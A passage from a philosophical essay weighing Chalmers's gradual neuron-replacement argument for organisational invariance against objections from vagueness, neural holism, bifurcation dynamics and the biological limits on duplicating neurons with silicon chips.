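But the evolutionary argument supports a milder indeterminacy than Mogensen needs. If an early worm was a borderline case, it was presumably unclear whether it had a very slight experience or none, whereas for X50 the choice is between the full experience of the basketball game and none. Mogensen derives this stronger indeterminacy from the vagueness of "brain", and he says that assuming consciousness is sharp comes close to begging the question against someone who identifies it with brain activity. That is fair if the assumption has no independent support. But someone already confident that experience is never borderline could treat this indeterminacy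 as a reason to doubt the identification, and to doubt most functional theories as well.

### The faint sentence

Epistemicists think that every vague term has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. On their view, removing some particular grain turns a heap into something else. If they are right, replacing some particular neuron ends the brain activity and, with it, a vivid experience. Supervaluationists have a milder version of the same problem, since "some system is the last to have the experience" is true on all ten boundaries in the table.

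Mogensen replies that a sudden loss of this kind is intelligible. He imagines writing out a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing less hard each time, until there is no sentence on the page. The writing gets fainter, but every copy that is still a sentence describes the socks as equally bright. In the same way, an experience could keep representing the uniforms as bright red while whatever carries the representation degrades, until there is no representation at all.

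Mogensen supports this with the old observation that if you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, you mostly attend to the blue of the sky. Joe would then have no easy way to notice that the carrier had degraded, so his failure to notice would be unsurprising.

This partly answers the complaint about brute discontinuities in the laws of nature. The physics of sand doesn't change at the exact boundary of "heap", if there is one, and on the identity theory, no law has to change at the exact boundary of "brain activity" either. But an identity theorist still has to believe that the difference between a headache and no headache can depend on where such a boundary lies.

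The comparison with handwriting is less convincing. A sentence that becomes too faint stops being a sentence, and loses its content, because nobody can read it any more. The activity in Joe's head still functions as well as ever. The surgery is more like replacing the ink, letter by letter, with chemically different ink, which would leave the sentence just as legible. Mogensen also allows that some unconscious carrier of a similar content might exist after the experience ends. In that case the content need not vanish with the experience, whereas the sentence's content is lost when the writing becomes illegible. The example shows that content can stay constant while its carrier degrades, but it gives no reason to think that silicon degrades the carrier.

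### A smooth equation with a sudden drop

Sudden changes are common in nature. A bridge, for example, can carry a slowly increasing load for hours and then collapse. Chalmers anticipates such examples in a note. He says that a small cause can have a large effect, but the underlying dependence is still continuous, so there are intermediate cases and experience would have to fade. He adds that continuous laws can't combine to produce a discontinuity.

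Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that this is a trap. What matters about a system is often the stable value it settles at, and that value can change abruptly after a tiny change in the conditions. They illustrate this with the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

H is the vividness of a person's experience, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative numbers. H settles where its rate of change is zero, which means that

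H(L + H² − H⁴) = 0.

One solution is H = 0. The others satisfy H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2. If L is between −1/4 and 0, there are two positive solutions. The higher one is stable and the lower one is not. When L is −0.2, for example, these solutions are about 0.85 and 0.53. If H starts at 0.9 it falls towards 0.85, and if it starts at 0.7 it rises towards 0.85. But if it starts at 0.4 it falls towards zero, which is also stable.

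| L | Stable positive value of H | Unstable positive value of H |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| −0.25 | the two values meet at 0.71 | the two values meet at 0.71 |
| −0.26 | none | none |

At L = −1/4 the square root is zero, so H² = 1/2 and H is about 0.71. If L is any lower, the expression under the root is negative and the only solution left is H = 0. As the surgeons reduce the number of neurons, vividness settles at slightly lower levels until it reaches about 0.71, and then one more replacement drops it to zero.

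Mogensen objects that H still passes through every intermediate value as it falls, and that we can't tell from the equation alone whether the fall is fast or slow. He is right, and the smaller the final step in L, the longer the fall takes. Starting from 0.71, H takes about 25 units of time to lose nine-tenths of its value if L is −0.26, about 170 if L is −0.2501, and about 1,600 if L is −0.250001. It never quite reaches zero. While H falls, the patient's experience grows dim but he still praises the bright uniforms, so for a time he is like Joe.

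But the fading argument is about a series of systems, and continuity in time doesn't guarantee continuity along the series. If we let each system settle before asking what it is like to be that system, no system has a vividness between zero and 0.71. Mogensen says that only the stability of certain values changes discontinuously, and that stability isn't a magnitude. However, the level at which vividness settles is a magnitude, and it jumps. Chalmers was therefore wrong to suggest that continuous laws can never produce a discontinuity, at least for long-run values.

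Mogensen's other, more serious objection is that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness follows an equation like this one. Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that the brain behaves in a similar way. In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, they attribute the brain activity that accompanies conscious access to this kind of abrupt transition. But their mechanism concerns neural activity, and every system in Chalmers's series has the same pattern of activity, with chips performing the functions of the missing neurons. If the original person's activity is above the threshold, so is Robot's. The critic needs a quantity that falls as silicon replaces neurons but has no effect on how anything fires, and a reason to think that vividness depends on it.

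Chalmers also objected that if replacing one neuron could end all of a person's experience, we could make that experience blink on and off by switching between the neuron and its replacement. Some psychologists think something like this happens anyway. Mogensen cites VanRullen (2016) and Herzog and colleagues (2020), who present evidence that perception comes in discrete frames, like a film. Part of the evidence is that a later event can affect how people perceive a stimulus, which suggests that the brain collects information for a while before it produces a conscious percept. If there are gaps between the frames, our experience stops and restarts all the time without our noticing.

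This makes the blinking less bizarre, but frames needn't have gaps between them, since each percept could last until the next replaces it. Any gaps in ordinary perception presumably occur because the brain is doing something different at those moments, whereas the swapped neuron would make experience blink while the brain went on doing the same thing.

### Less of the same experience

In *Quantity of experience*, Nick Bostrom (2006) proposes another way for experience to decline without Joe being wrong about it. He first argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, even though the experiences are exactly alike. If there were only one experience, copying a brain in severe pain would add no suffering, so there would be nothing wrong with it. He then argues that there can be a fraction of an experience.

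Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines building it from unreliable parts. A logic gate that should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 might work correctly 99 per cent of the time. A run of a thousand operations would then be free of errors only about once in 23,000 attempts, but suppose that the computer gets through the whole program by luck. If the gates had been perfectly reliable, there would have been a conscious mind, and if they had been purely random, there would have been none. It would be arbitrary for the mind to vanish at some exact level of reliability, and there is no reason for one part of the experience to survive rather than another. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience falls while its quality stays the same, so a system might produce 0.85 of a mind. Having 0.3 of a pain instead of a whole one means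 there is less pain, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two are.

If Joe's experience declined like this, he would still see bright red and correctly say so, but there would be less of his experience. Mogensen objects that if the quality never changes, then either Robot is conscious too or a vivid experience vanishes at the last step of the series. Bostrom can reply that if the quantity has fallen steadily, only about a hundred-billionth of an experience is left to vanish at that step. A stick shortened from one end stays equally thick until it is gone, and nobody thinks this requires a discontinuity in nature.

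It is harder to explain why silicon would reduce the quantity of experience at all. In Bostrom's examples, the quantity falls because the parts become unreliable or because an engineer only partly separates two copies of a computer. Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced, and on Bostrom's assumption about computers, Robot would have the full quantity, so the critic has to add that the material affects the quantity. Bostrom claims only to have undermined one argument for organisational invariance, and says the principle might be plausible on other grounds.

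### Replacing only the visual neurons

All these proposals face a problem if the surgeons replace the visual neurons first. One would then expect Joe to be conscious but blind, and wrong when he praised the uniforms, whether his visual experience ended suddenly, became indeterminate for a while or dwindled in quantity.

Mogensen answers this problem with an assumption he calls neural holism. It holds that, at any moment, one overarching pattern of brain activity realises all of a person's experience. The activity that encodes the sound of the crowd produces an experience only as part of such a pattern. So Joe can't keep his hearing and lose his sight in this way. He has the whole original experience if the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, and no experience otherwise.

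Suppose the visual neurons make up 30 per cent of the brain, and we apply the same ten boundaries as before. If surgeons replace only the visual neurons with silicon chips, the pattern counts as brain activity on every boundary, so Joe both sees and hears the game. His sight is as good as ever, although it now depends on silicon. If the surgeons then replace the neurons for hearing and some others, until half the brain is silicon, it becomes indeterminate whether he sees, hears or feels anything. A biological theorist who takes this view has to accept that chips can contribute to conscious vision, as long as enough neurons remain.

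Holism doesn't imply that people who go blind after brain damage also lose their hearing. As Mogensen explains, their brain activity forms a different overall pattern, which contains no visual information and is entirely neural. In Joe's case, the visual information is still there, but silicon carries it.

Suppose that half of Joe's brain is silicon, and that the remaining neurons could support a headache by themselves. This reply implies that, while the chips are running, it is indeterminate whether he has one. If someone cuts their power, his badly damaged brain consists only of neurons, and he definitely has a headache, even if the tissue that registers the pain carries on exactly as before. A convinced holist might accept this, but it seems about as odd as the mistakes that holism was meant to avoid attributing to Joe.

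Neural holism has some independent support from a more general view, phenomenal holism, which holds that each part of your experience, such as the sound of the crowd, is conscious only because it is part of everything you are experiencing at the time. This would explain why hearing the crowd and seeing the uniforms are parts of a single experience. Neural holism follows from phenomenal holism if one also identifies a person's total experience with an overarching pattern of brain activity, and the parts of the experience with parts of the pattern. Chalmers himself accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats.

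Mogensen therefore presents Chalmers with a dilemma. If Chalmers keeps holism, he can't use the fading argument against a biological theorist who accepts both vagueness and holism, because she can say that no system in the series is both conscious and badly wrong about its own experience. If he gives up holism, his reason for doing so may also undermine the argument, since one of the best reasons is a local theory like Lamme's, which casts doubt on his premise about self-knowledge.

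Chalmers can keep phenomenal holism without accepting neural holism, because he doesn't identify experience with brain activity. But this doesn't save his argument, which is meant to show that his opponent's position has an implausible consequence, because she does identify the two.

The other half of the dilemma is easier to resist. Mogensen mentions Lee (2014), who argues against holism without relying on a local theory of consciousness, though Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections. One could also reject neural holism because of what it implies about the headache and the power cut, a reason that doesn't depend on whether ordinary people can report their experiences. Mogensen grants that one can deny holism, but not vagueness, without begging the question against biological theories. A biological theorist who denies holism still has to say what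 Joe experiences when only his visual neurons are silicon.

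## Whether an exact duplicate in another material is lawfully possible

Critics who appeal to vagueness or holism accept that a silicon chip could perform all of a neuron's functions. Other critics deny this. If they are right, no series of functional isomorphs leads from Chalmers at the basketball game to Robot, so there is no need to say what it is like to be Joe.

Chalmers answered a simple version of this objection in 1995, expecting some readers to dismiss the replacement of neurons with chips as science fiction. He wrote that we already have artificial arms and legs, and that he saw no reason why an artificial neuron should be impossible in principle. He conceded that the chips might be too big to fit in a skull. But he argued that gradual replacement would surely be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary if organisational invariance held only for those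 systems.

Lack of room is a weak objection because surgeons could keep bulky processors outside the body and connect them by radio. A radio signal travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a processor up to 150 kilometres away could in principle receive a signal and return a response within a millisecond, ignoring computing time. The harder question is whether anything except a neuron could produce the right response.

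### What a neuron does besides fire

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that neuroscience no longer supports the simple picture in which a neuron adds up the signals it receives and either fires or doesn't. She thinks Putnam's bet that very different physical systems can share psychological states is much less favourable than it looked in 1967, because a function limits which materials can perform it. Her simplest example is colour. The greyish pink of a brain is not one of its functional properties, but probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green functional duplicate.

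The table lists some of what neurons do and what a replacement would have to do among living cells.

| What the living cell does | What the replacement would have to do |
|---|---|
| Releases chemicals at its synapses, sometimes from a single branch without the whole cell firing | Release the same chemicals from the same places at the same times |
| Exchanges molecules directly with its neighbours through channels called gap junctions | Supply those molecules and accept the neighbours' molecules |
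| Responds to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through cell membranes | Detect the gas and react as the cell's interior would |
| Uses the molecule ATP as fuel, while ATP also acts as a signal between cells | Produce the same signals without the same need for fuel |
| Changes its connections and its own sensitivity as it is used | Change in the same ways, perhaps for decades |
| Contributes to electric fields that affect other neurons | Produce the same fields in the surrounding tissue |

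Cao argues that the brain's metabolism and its handling of information are intertwined, and fuel is a good example. Engineers normally treat a computer's power supply as separate from its calculations. In the brain, ATP supplies energy, but it and a related molecule, adenosine, also affect how neurons respond. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking adenosine receptors. To be an exact duplicate, a battery-powered chip would have to reproduce these effects as well.

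Other cells add to the difficulty. Astrocytes, a type of glia, help regulate synapses, and Cao cites evidence that in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. Chalmers allowed for this by saying that chips could replace glia too, but having to replace more parts makes the operation less like swapping one switch for another.

Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, find this case convincing. They add that a cell membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond differently to different chemicals, and that many changes inside a cell build up without immediately affecting its firing. They conclude that probably only another biological neuron could match a neuron's input and output precisely enough.

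The evidence shows only that a chip which copied just the pattern of firing would leave out a lot that affects behaviour. It doesn't rule out an artificial device that could make nitric oxide, sense it and respond at the right moment. The chemical work also gets easier as more neurons are replaced, because two chips can use a digital message in place of nitric oxide. The final silicon brain might therefore be easier to build than the half-silicon brains that Chalmers needs to reach it.

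The chips would still have to compute what all those molecules would have done. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Even if a computer could calculate anything the brain does given unlimited time, it might not be able to do so in the time and space available. In that case, she says, the laws of nature would rule out some simulations. The forum post *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* also doubts that artificial neurons could reproduce what real ones do, and argues that having to match how long they take as well would make equivalence impossible.

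This would be decisive if a chip had to simulate every protein, but nobody has shown that it must. Engineers can predict how a gas will push a piston without following each molecule, and a chip might similarly predict a neuron's output from a few thousand quantities instead of billions. Whether neurons allow this shortcut is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for different kinds of signal.

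### A millisecond here or there

Cao's objection leaves open that a clever enough engineer might succeed. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who credits Cao with changing his mind about the importance of biological details, thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate is confused. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he says that functional similarity is a matter of degree. We can describe what a system does more coarsely or more finely, and any two systems differ if we describe them finely enough.

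He uses timing to make the point. Suppose some process in a silicon brain takes a millisecond longer than in the original, or two processes that coincided in the original now happen at slightly different times. He thinks it makes no sense to ask how accurate the timing has to be in a perfect duplicate, and that there are only systems that resemble the original to various degrees.

Brains contain rhythms, and the effect of a signal can depend on where in the cycle it arrives. At 25 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 40 milliseconds, so a delay of one millisecond is a fortieth of a cycle, or 9 degrees. Functionalists have often ignored time because their favourite examples, such as a word processor that can run on a fast computer or a slow one, make it look irrelevant.

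Suppose two groups of neurons produce equally strong waves at this frequency, and the waves add together. If chips delay one group's waves, the combined wave gets weaker.

| Delay | Shift in phase | Strength of the combined wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0° | 100% |
| 1 ms | 9° | 99.7% |
| 5 ms | 45° | 92% |
| 10 ms | 90° | 71% |
| 20 ms | 180° | 0% |

A one-millisecond delay makes almost no difference here, but if a signal passes through twenty chips that each add a millisecond, the two waves cancel out. Electronic components are usually much faster than neurons, so an engineer could easily avoid these delays. But she couldn't avoid every difference in timing, however small, and Godfrey-Smith's argument requires only that some remain.

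Godfrey-Smith also cares about rhythms because he conjectures that experience depends on the combination of the brain's large, slow-changing electrical patterns with the more precise signals between cells. The slow patterns depend partly on ion movements too weak to make a neuron fire.

Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies. In 2003, van Swinderen and Greenspan moved shapes through flies' visual fields and recorded brain activity at 20 to 30 cycles a second. The activity depended on the shape and on whether the fly had learned to associate it with a reward, and it fell sharply when the fly was in a sleep-like state. Grabowska and colleagues (2020) later showed flies a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates. The rhythm in a fly's brain usually matched the flicker of the larger object, which flies tend to prefer. When the experimenters switched on a reward circuit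 to make the smaller object more attractive, the rhythm tended to match its flicker instead.

These experiments connect the rhythms with attention, at least in flies, but they don't show that the rhythms produce experience or do anything that signals between chips couldn't do. Electric lights constantly expose us to flicker that might disturb the brain's rhythms, and Block asked Godfrey-Smith why this has no obvious effects on our experience if the rhythms matter so much. Godfrey-Smith doesn't have an answer. Ordinary flicker may be too fast or too weak to disturb the rhythms much, but in that case the fly experiments are weaker evidence about what would happen if something did.

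If the rhythms affect anything else in the brain, Chalmers can include them in its functional organisation. A part in his definition could be a small region of fluid rather than a cell, with states that represent the strength of the electric field there. Chips could exchange signals about the field without producing one. Godfrey-Smith would object that an artificial system must have such patterns, not merely model them. But if the modelled field had all the same effects on the rest of the system, his objection would become that duplicating the organisation isn't enough for experience, rather than that silicon can't duplicate it.

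### Uncomputable neurons and noisy ones

Another reason to think chips could never replace neurons is that neurons might solve problems no computer can solve in general. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. If neurons could solve problems of this kind, digital chips couldn't imitate them.

Roger Penrose suggests that the correct theory of quantum gravity may contain an uncomputable element, and argues from a theorem of Kurt Gödel that human thought goes beyond computation. The theorem implies that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic has a true sentence it can't prove. Penrose thinks we can see that such sentences are true. Chalmers replies that we can see only that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true, and that we might be unable to tell whether a system as complicated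 as a simulated brain is consistent. He adds that nothing in physical theory points to uncomputable laws, so without the argument from Gödel there is little reason to believe in them.

If the behaviour of neurons were uncomputable, chips that compute could not duplicate it, but an artificial device that used the same unusual physics might. Even if uncomputability ruled out every silicon isomorph, that would not count against organisational invariance, which is a claim only about systems that share the same organisation.

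A more realistic worry is that brains are continuous while digital chips round off their numbers. In some systems, tiny errors grow quickly. Suppose an error of one part in ten billion doubles every 10 milliseconds. After 33 doublings, or about a third of a second, the error is as large as the quantity itself. Using twice as many decimal places only postpones this to about two thirds of a second. No digital copy of such a system could match it for long.

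Chalmers replies that no brain could keep matching itself either, because random fluctuations constantly disturb biological processes. Beyond a certain point, extra precision therefore makes no difference to what a neuron can reliably do. A chip accurate to that point may still lead to different behaviour on a particular occasion, but the original brain might have behaved that way too if the noise had been slightly different. He adds that engineers could also imitate the noise. He concludes that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing" for duplicating our cognitive capacities.

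A duplicate only has to share the range of things you might do and how likely you are to do each of them, which is a good answer to the demand for perfect accuracy. If someone copied you atom by atom, noise would soon make you and your copy behave differently, but nobody would say that the copy had failed to share your organisation.

Godfrey-Smith answers that comparing single operations isn't enough, because small differences build up. Suppose a neuron's firing time varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of one millisecond, while a chip always fires half a millisecond after that average. Nobody could tell them apart from a single firing. In a chain of a hundred neurons, the random variations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only 10 milliseconds. In a chain of a hundred chips, the delays add up to 50 milliseconds, which is five standard deviations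 from the neuron chain's average.

Staying within the brain's noise at each step is therefore not enough. But for any fixed number of steps, a small enough bias would be undetectable. In the example, if the chip is late by only a thousandth of a millisecond on average and otherwise varies as a neuron does, the extra delay doesn't reach one standard deviation until the chain has a million steps. Chalmers can require the chips to have a small enough bias, though this makes them harder to build.

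Learning raises a more serious problem. Godfrey-Smith points out that normal activity changes neurons, so they don't respond in the same way twice to the same stimulus. Whether a connection between two neurons strengthens or weakens can depend on which fires first, sometimes by only a few milliseconds. A chip that was always slightly late could reverse the order, weaken a connection that the living brain would have strengthened, and so affect everything the person learned afterwards.

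He says that a brain's own activity and the biological processes around it are always changing the rules it follows. This doesn't by itself put brains outside Chalmers's definition. A fixed rule that includes a counter can describe a device that responds twice as strongly after its tenth signal, even though the device appears to change its rule. Similarly, a complete description of a neuron could include the strength of its connections, the number of its receptors and which of its genes are active. The rules for how these change would then be part of the organisation.

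But this makes the description much larger. If hormones, blood flow and the rest of the body affect how neurons change, a duplicate has to respond to all of them correctly for as long as the comparison lasts. Cao notes that one could perhaps ignore plasticity when comparing two brains over a few hundred milliseconds. But Chalmers's basketball game lasts a couple of hours, and a person's dispositions include what he would do next year if he practised the piano.

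There is also reason to expect that many small differences wouldn't build up. Cells continually lose and replace their molecules, and neurons have mechanisms that return their activity to its usual level after a disturbance. Cao quotes Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the relevant patterns in the brain to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air moving through it changes. If brains correct their own errors, they may correct some of a chip's errors too. Godfrey-Smith is right that one can't assume this, but it would also be a mistake to assume that errors always grow.

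### Whether fixing behaviour fixes the grain

Godfrey-Smith complains that no level of detail is privileged. Chalmers's principle that the grain must be fine enough to fix behavioural dispositions might seem to answer this. On this principle, whether we must include a difference in the position of a few ions depends on whether it affects behaviour.

However, behaviour can also be described at a finer or coarser grain. Suppose that Joe and the original Chalmers both say "What a bright red!", but Joe starts a millisecond later. Whether they have the same disposition depends on whether we count the timing as well as the words. Godfrey-Smith makes the same point about lifting an arm a millimetre higher than last time. We can use Chalmers's principle to work out how detailed the internal description has to be once we know which differences in behaviour count, but not to work out which ones do.

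The thesis faces different problems depending on how closely an isomorph's behaviour must match the original's. If it must match to the microsecond, the only isomorph of a human brain might be another human brain, which would make the thesis almost trivial. If only words and large movements must match, a much cruder system could be an isomorph, and it becomes less plausible that all isomorphs have exactly the same experience. For example, two people can describe a headache in the same words even though one feels it a little more sharply.

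Chalmers could choose a standard between these, based on the brain's variability. A difference in behaviour smaller than the person's usual variation from one occasion to the next seems a poor reason to deny that the dispositions are the same. This standard is not arbitrary, although it is not perfectly exact, and it would vary from one action to another. For example, a violinist's finger movements are more consistent than her conversation.

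Some changes of material would meet even a demanding standard. Nearly all the carbon in a brain is carbon-12, but carbon-13, which has an extra neutron, forms the same compounds. A brain made with carbon-13 would still consist of living neurons, and its chemical reactions would run at only slightly different speeds. Such a brain could very likely do everything an ordinary one does. So duplicates in a different material are probably possible if the difference is small enough, and the question is how far the material can change before the organisation has to change too. Silicon chips differ from an ordinary brain much more than a carbon-13 brain would, and Cao's evidence suggests that they may differ too much.

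### The argument without exact duplicates

Godfrey-Smith concludes there is no reason to believe experience stays the same during gradual replacement. Small functional differences will accumulate as the surgeons work, "first a little, then a lot", and experience could fade or change along with them. He makes the same point about switching between two circuits, where the person may not notice a change but someone measuring closely enough from outside will find one.

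This defeats the claim that every system in Chalmers's series is functionally identical. But the case of Joe doesn't depend on exact sameness. Even if Joe spoke a few milliseconds late and moved his arms slightly differently, he would still sincerely praise the bright uniforms. If his experience had faded, he would be as wrong about it as he was in the original story, and his mistake would be just as hard to accept.

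Chalmers could therefore use the argument to support a looser thesis, that systems with similar enough organisation have similar experiences. This thesis doesn't require anyone to define a perfect duplicate. According to Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, the standard functionalist view already includes the claim that similar functional organisations go with correspondingly similar mental properties, as well as the claim that identical organisations go with identical mental properties.

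Godfrey-Smith shows that there will be some differences, but Chalmers's argument fails only if they are large enough to affect what Joe believes about his experience. If they grow until Joe says that the uniforms look rather washed out, his experience may fade and he may be right about it, as when someone falls asleep. If they stay so small that he sincerely describes everything as vivid, Chalmers can still ask how he could be so wrong.

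Cao's evidence could supply that. If nothing like a silicon chip can stand in for a neuron even approximately, then Joe's brain will stop working long before half of it is silicon, and he won't be able to answer sensibly when asked about his headache at the basketball game. But this claim is much stronger than the claim that no chip can match a neuron exactly. Cao is fairly optimistic about artificial systems that reproduce a single, narrowly defined ability. She mainly doubts that they could reproduce the whole collection of states and processes that make up an ordinary mental life.

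### What engineers have built

Existing devices show roughly how far engineering is from Chalmers's chip. According to *Duplicating the Brain*, Mahowald and Douglas presented an analogue circuit in 1991 with some of the functional characteristics of a biological neuron. Later devices have come closer in particular respects. In 2019, Abu-Hassan and colleagues described circuits whose voltages responded to a wide range of injected currents almost as rat neurons' voltages did. In 2025, engineers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported an artificial neuron made partly from protein wires that bacteria produce. It works at about a tenth of a volt, roughly the size of the signal in a living cell.

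Matching a cell's voltage is an achievement, because a device with much stronger signals would be hard to connect to living tissue. But a neuron's neighbours respond to more than its voltage. Neither result shows that a device could replace a neuron in a brain, with its thousands of synapses, diffusing chemicals and ability to learn.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron. They needed networks with five to eight layers, but a single hidden layer was enough once they removed one type of receptor from the neuron model. These results support Cao's view that a neuron is much more than a simple switch. They are also mildly encouraging for Chalmers, since the networks predicted the output well without simulating every ion channel. However, the comparison did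 not cover any features of living neurons that the neuron model left out.

Some prostheses interact with real brain circuits. Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They recorded how activity in one part of the hippocampus predicted activity in the next when a patient remembered something. They then stimulated the tissue in the predicted pattern, and the patients' performance on memory tests improved by about a third. Their device assisted a living circuit rather than replacing it, and it improved memory, whereas Chalmers's chip is supposed to leave everything as it was.

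Other simulations cover a whole brain, but only a very small one. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues used the wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain to simulate more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that help a real fly begin to feed. The simulated neurons only add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, and the model leaves out gap junctions and diffusing chemicals. So for some behaviour, the pattern of connections seems to matter more than the details that Cao emphasises. But predicting which neurons are active when a fly tastes sugar falls far short of reproducing everything the fly might do, and the model doesn't learn as a fly does.

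None of these devices comes close to Chalmers's chip, but this isn't evidence that the laws of nature forbid it. People failed to build flying machines for centuries before 1903. A specific function that only neurons could perform would count against the chip, but Cao's list of complications doesn't identify one.

### Three ways biology might matter

People who say that consciousness requires biology may mean different things. In a note, Pelczar distinguishes Cao's view from Block's. Cao thinks biological material matters because of its function, which no other material can perform. Block thinks it may matter in some way beyond its function.

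| View | Could a silicon brain share a human brain's organisation? | Does it conflict with organisational invariance? |
|---|---|---|
| Cao | Probably not | No |
| Block | Perhaps, and he is willing to assume so | Yes, if such a brain could lack experience |
| Seth | Less clear | Depends on why living material matters |

Block mentions many of the same complications as Cao. In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, he says that it may be difficult or impossible to simulate gap junctions and slowly spreading transmitters in real time in a small space. But he sets these problems aside and assumes that Chalmers's scenario is possible. His main complaint is that the argument begs the question. He says that even if new hardware made no difference to behaviour, it wouldn't follow that experience stayed the same.

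Block developed his view in a 2025 paper, "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" As SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* summarises it, he distinguishes the computational roles in a brain from the processes that fill them. For example, a role might be to stop another neuron from firing, and the process that fills it might be a chemical crossing a synapse. Most functionalists assume that only the role matters to consciousness, but Block argues that they have neglected the possibility that the biological processes are necessary too.

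One candidate is the way signals in the brain keep switching between electrical and chemical forms. Block acknowledges that inhibition doesn't strictly require chemistry, because some electrical synapses also inhibit neurons. Learning seems to depend more on chemical synapses, at least in animals. Block doesn't claim to know why such processes would produce experience, and says that if biology is crucial, we need a breakthrough to explain why.

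The blog post objects that any process that fills a role must consist of smaller parts playing smaller roles. For example, a chemical signal crosses a synapse because molecules bind to other molecules and open channels. If we describe those roles too, Block's view begins to look like finer-grained functionalism. Block answers that at some lower level we reach something that isn't computation, unless the whole physical world is made of information. This may be true, but it doesn't tell us which of the many processes above that level matter to experience, or why a different process that played the same role wouldn't suffice.

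Godfrey-Smith has a similar doubt about the electrochemical candidate. A nervous system that used only electrical connections might be very fast but bad at rewiring itself through learning. One that broadcast chemicals without targeted connections might work only in simple animals that didn't need speed. Combining electricity with chemistry is a sensible solution to both problems, which would explain why brains do it even if the combination has nothing to do with experience.

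Godfrey-Smith thinks his own proposal does better. At any moment, a person's experience combines what she is attending to with background things, bodily feelings and mood. He thinks that if large patterns of brain activity depend on all these influences at once, that would help to explain why experience has this form. He may be right, but it wouldn't explain why a silicon system with equally rich patterns of influence would have no experience, and he doesn't say that it would have none. He thinks a conscious artificial system would need hardware with activity physically similar to a brain's, though it might not have to be alive or made of the same materials.

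The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a view more closely tied to life. Pober and Schwitzgebel quote his thesis that "consciousness depends on intrinsic properties of its material biological basis". This is a form of biological naturalism, which *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) defines as the view that consciousness occurs only in the right kind of biological system. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth contrasts biological naturalism with the idea that artificial intelligence might become conscious as it becomes more capable. One process he considers important is autopoiesis, in which a living thing continually produces and maintains its own parts, using material from food, which a chip doesn't do.

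Whether Seth's view conflicts with Chalmers's depends on what self-maintenance does for the brain. If it affects how neurons signal and learn, it belongs in the functional organisation, and a chip that lacked its effects would not be a proper replacement. Seth's view would then support Cao's. If a chip could reproduce all those effects without maintaining itself, and the resulting brain still lacked experience, Chalmers would be wrong. Anyone who defends this second possibility would also have to say what Joe experiences when half his brain maintains itself and the other half doesn't.

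Some views that emphasise biology still allow for consciousness in other materials. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes Milinkovic and Aru's view that consciousness may require a biological style of computation, in which processes at different scales can't be separated and the use of energy is part of how the system works. On this view, a non-biological system could in principle compute in this way too. Saad, in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, warns that many claims that link consciousness closely to biology don't settle whether an artificial system could be conscious. The claim that would matter most is that, in our world, anything with experiences must have biological states. Someone could believe that life explains how our consciousness evolved, or that our feelings are mostly about our bodies, without accepting that claim.

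In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel identifies a difficulty for anyone who answers yes. If they say that computers could never match the broad abilities of a conscious animal, such as a frog's ability to find its way around and catch flies, they have to name an ability that computers can't have and show that consciousness requires it. If they accept that a computer could have all these abilities but say it would still lack consciousness, then consciousness no longer seems to play an important part in psychology. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule out either position, but he thinks the burden of proof falls on people who hold them.

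### Experience in materials that duplicate nothing

Even if Cao is right that only neurons can do what neurons do, it doesn't follow that only neurons can produce experience. An octopus's brain doesn't duplicate a human brain's fine-grained organisation, yet many people think octopuses feel pain. Pober and Schwitzgebel use a similar idea to argue, without relying on neuron replacement, that other materials could support experience.

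They think it very likely that, over its whole history, the observable universe contains at least a thousand species with roughly human abilities to pursue goals, communicate and cooperate. It has about a trillion galaxies, so that requires only one such species per billion galaxies. These species would probably not all have the same chemistry. Using only the elements in our own amino acids, chemists can describe around 10^54 possible alternative sets. Silicon probably can't replace carbon as the backbone of living molecules, but in sulphuric acid it might play a larger supporting role than it does on Earth.

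Pober and Schwitzgebel then appeal to a principle modelled on Copernicus's discovery that the Earth has no special place in the solar system. Without evidence to the contrary, we should assume that we are not privileged among sophisticated species in being conscious. If only species with our chemistry were conscious, we would be suspiciously lucky. They conclude that experience probably occurs in substantially different materials.

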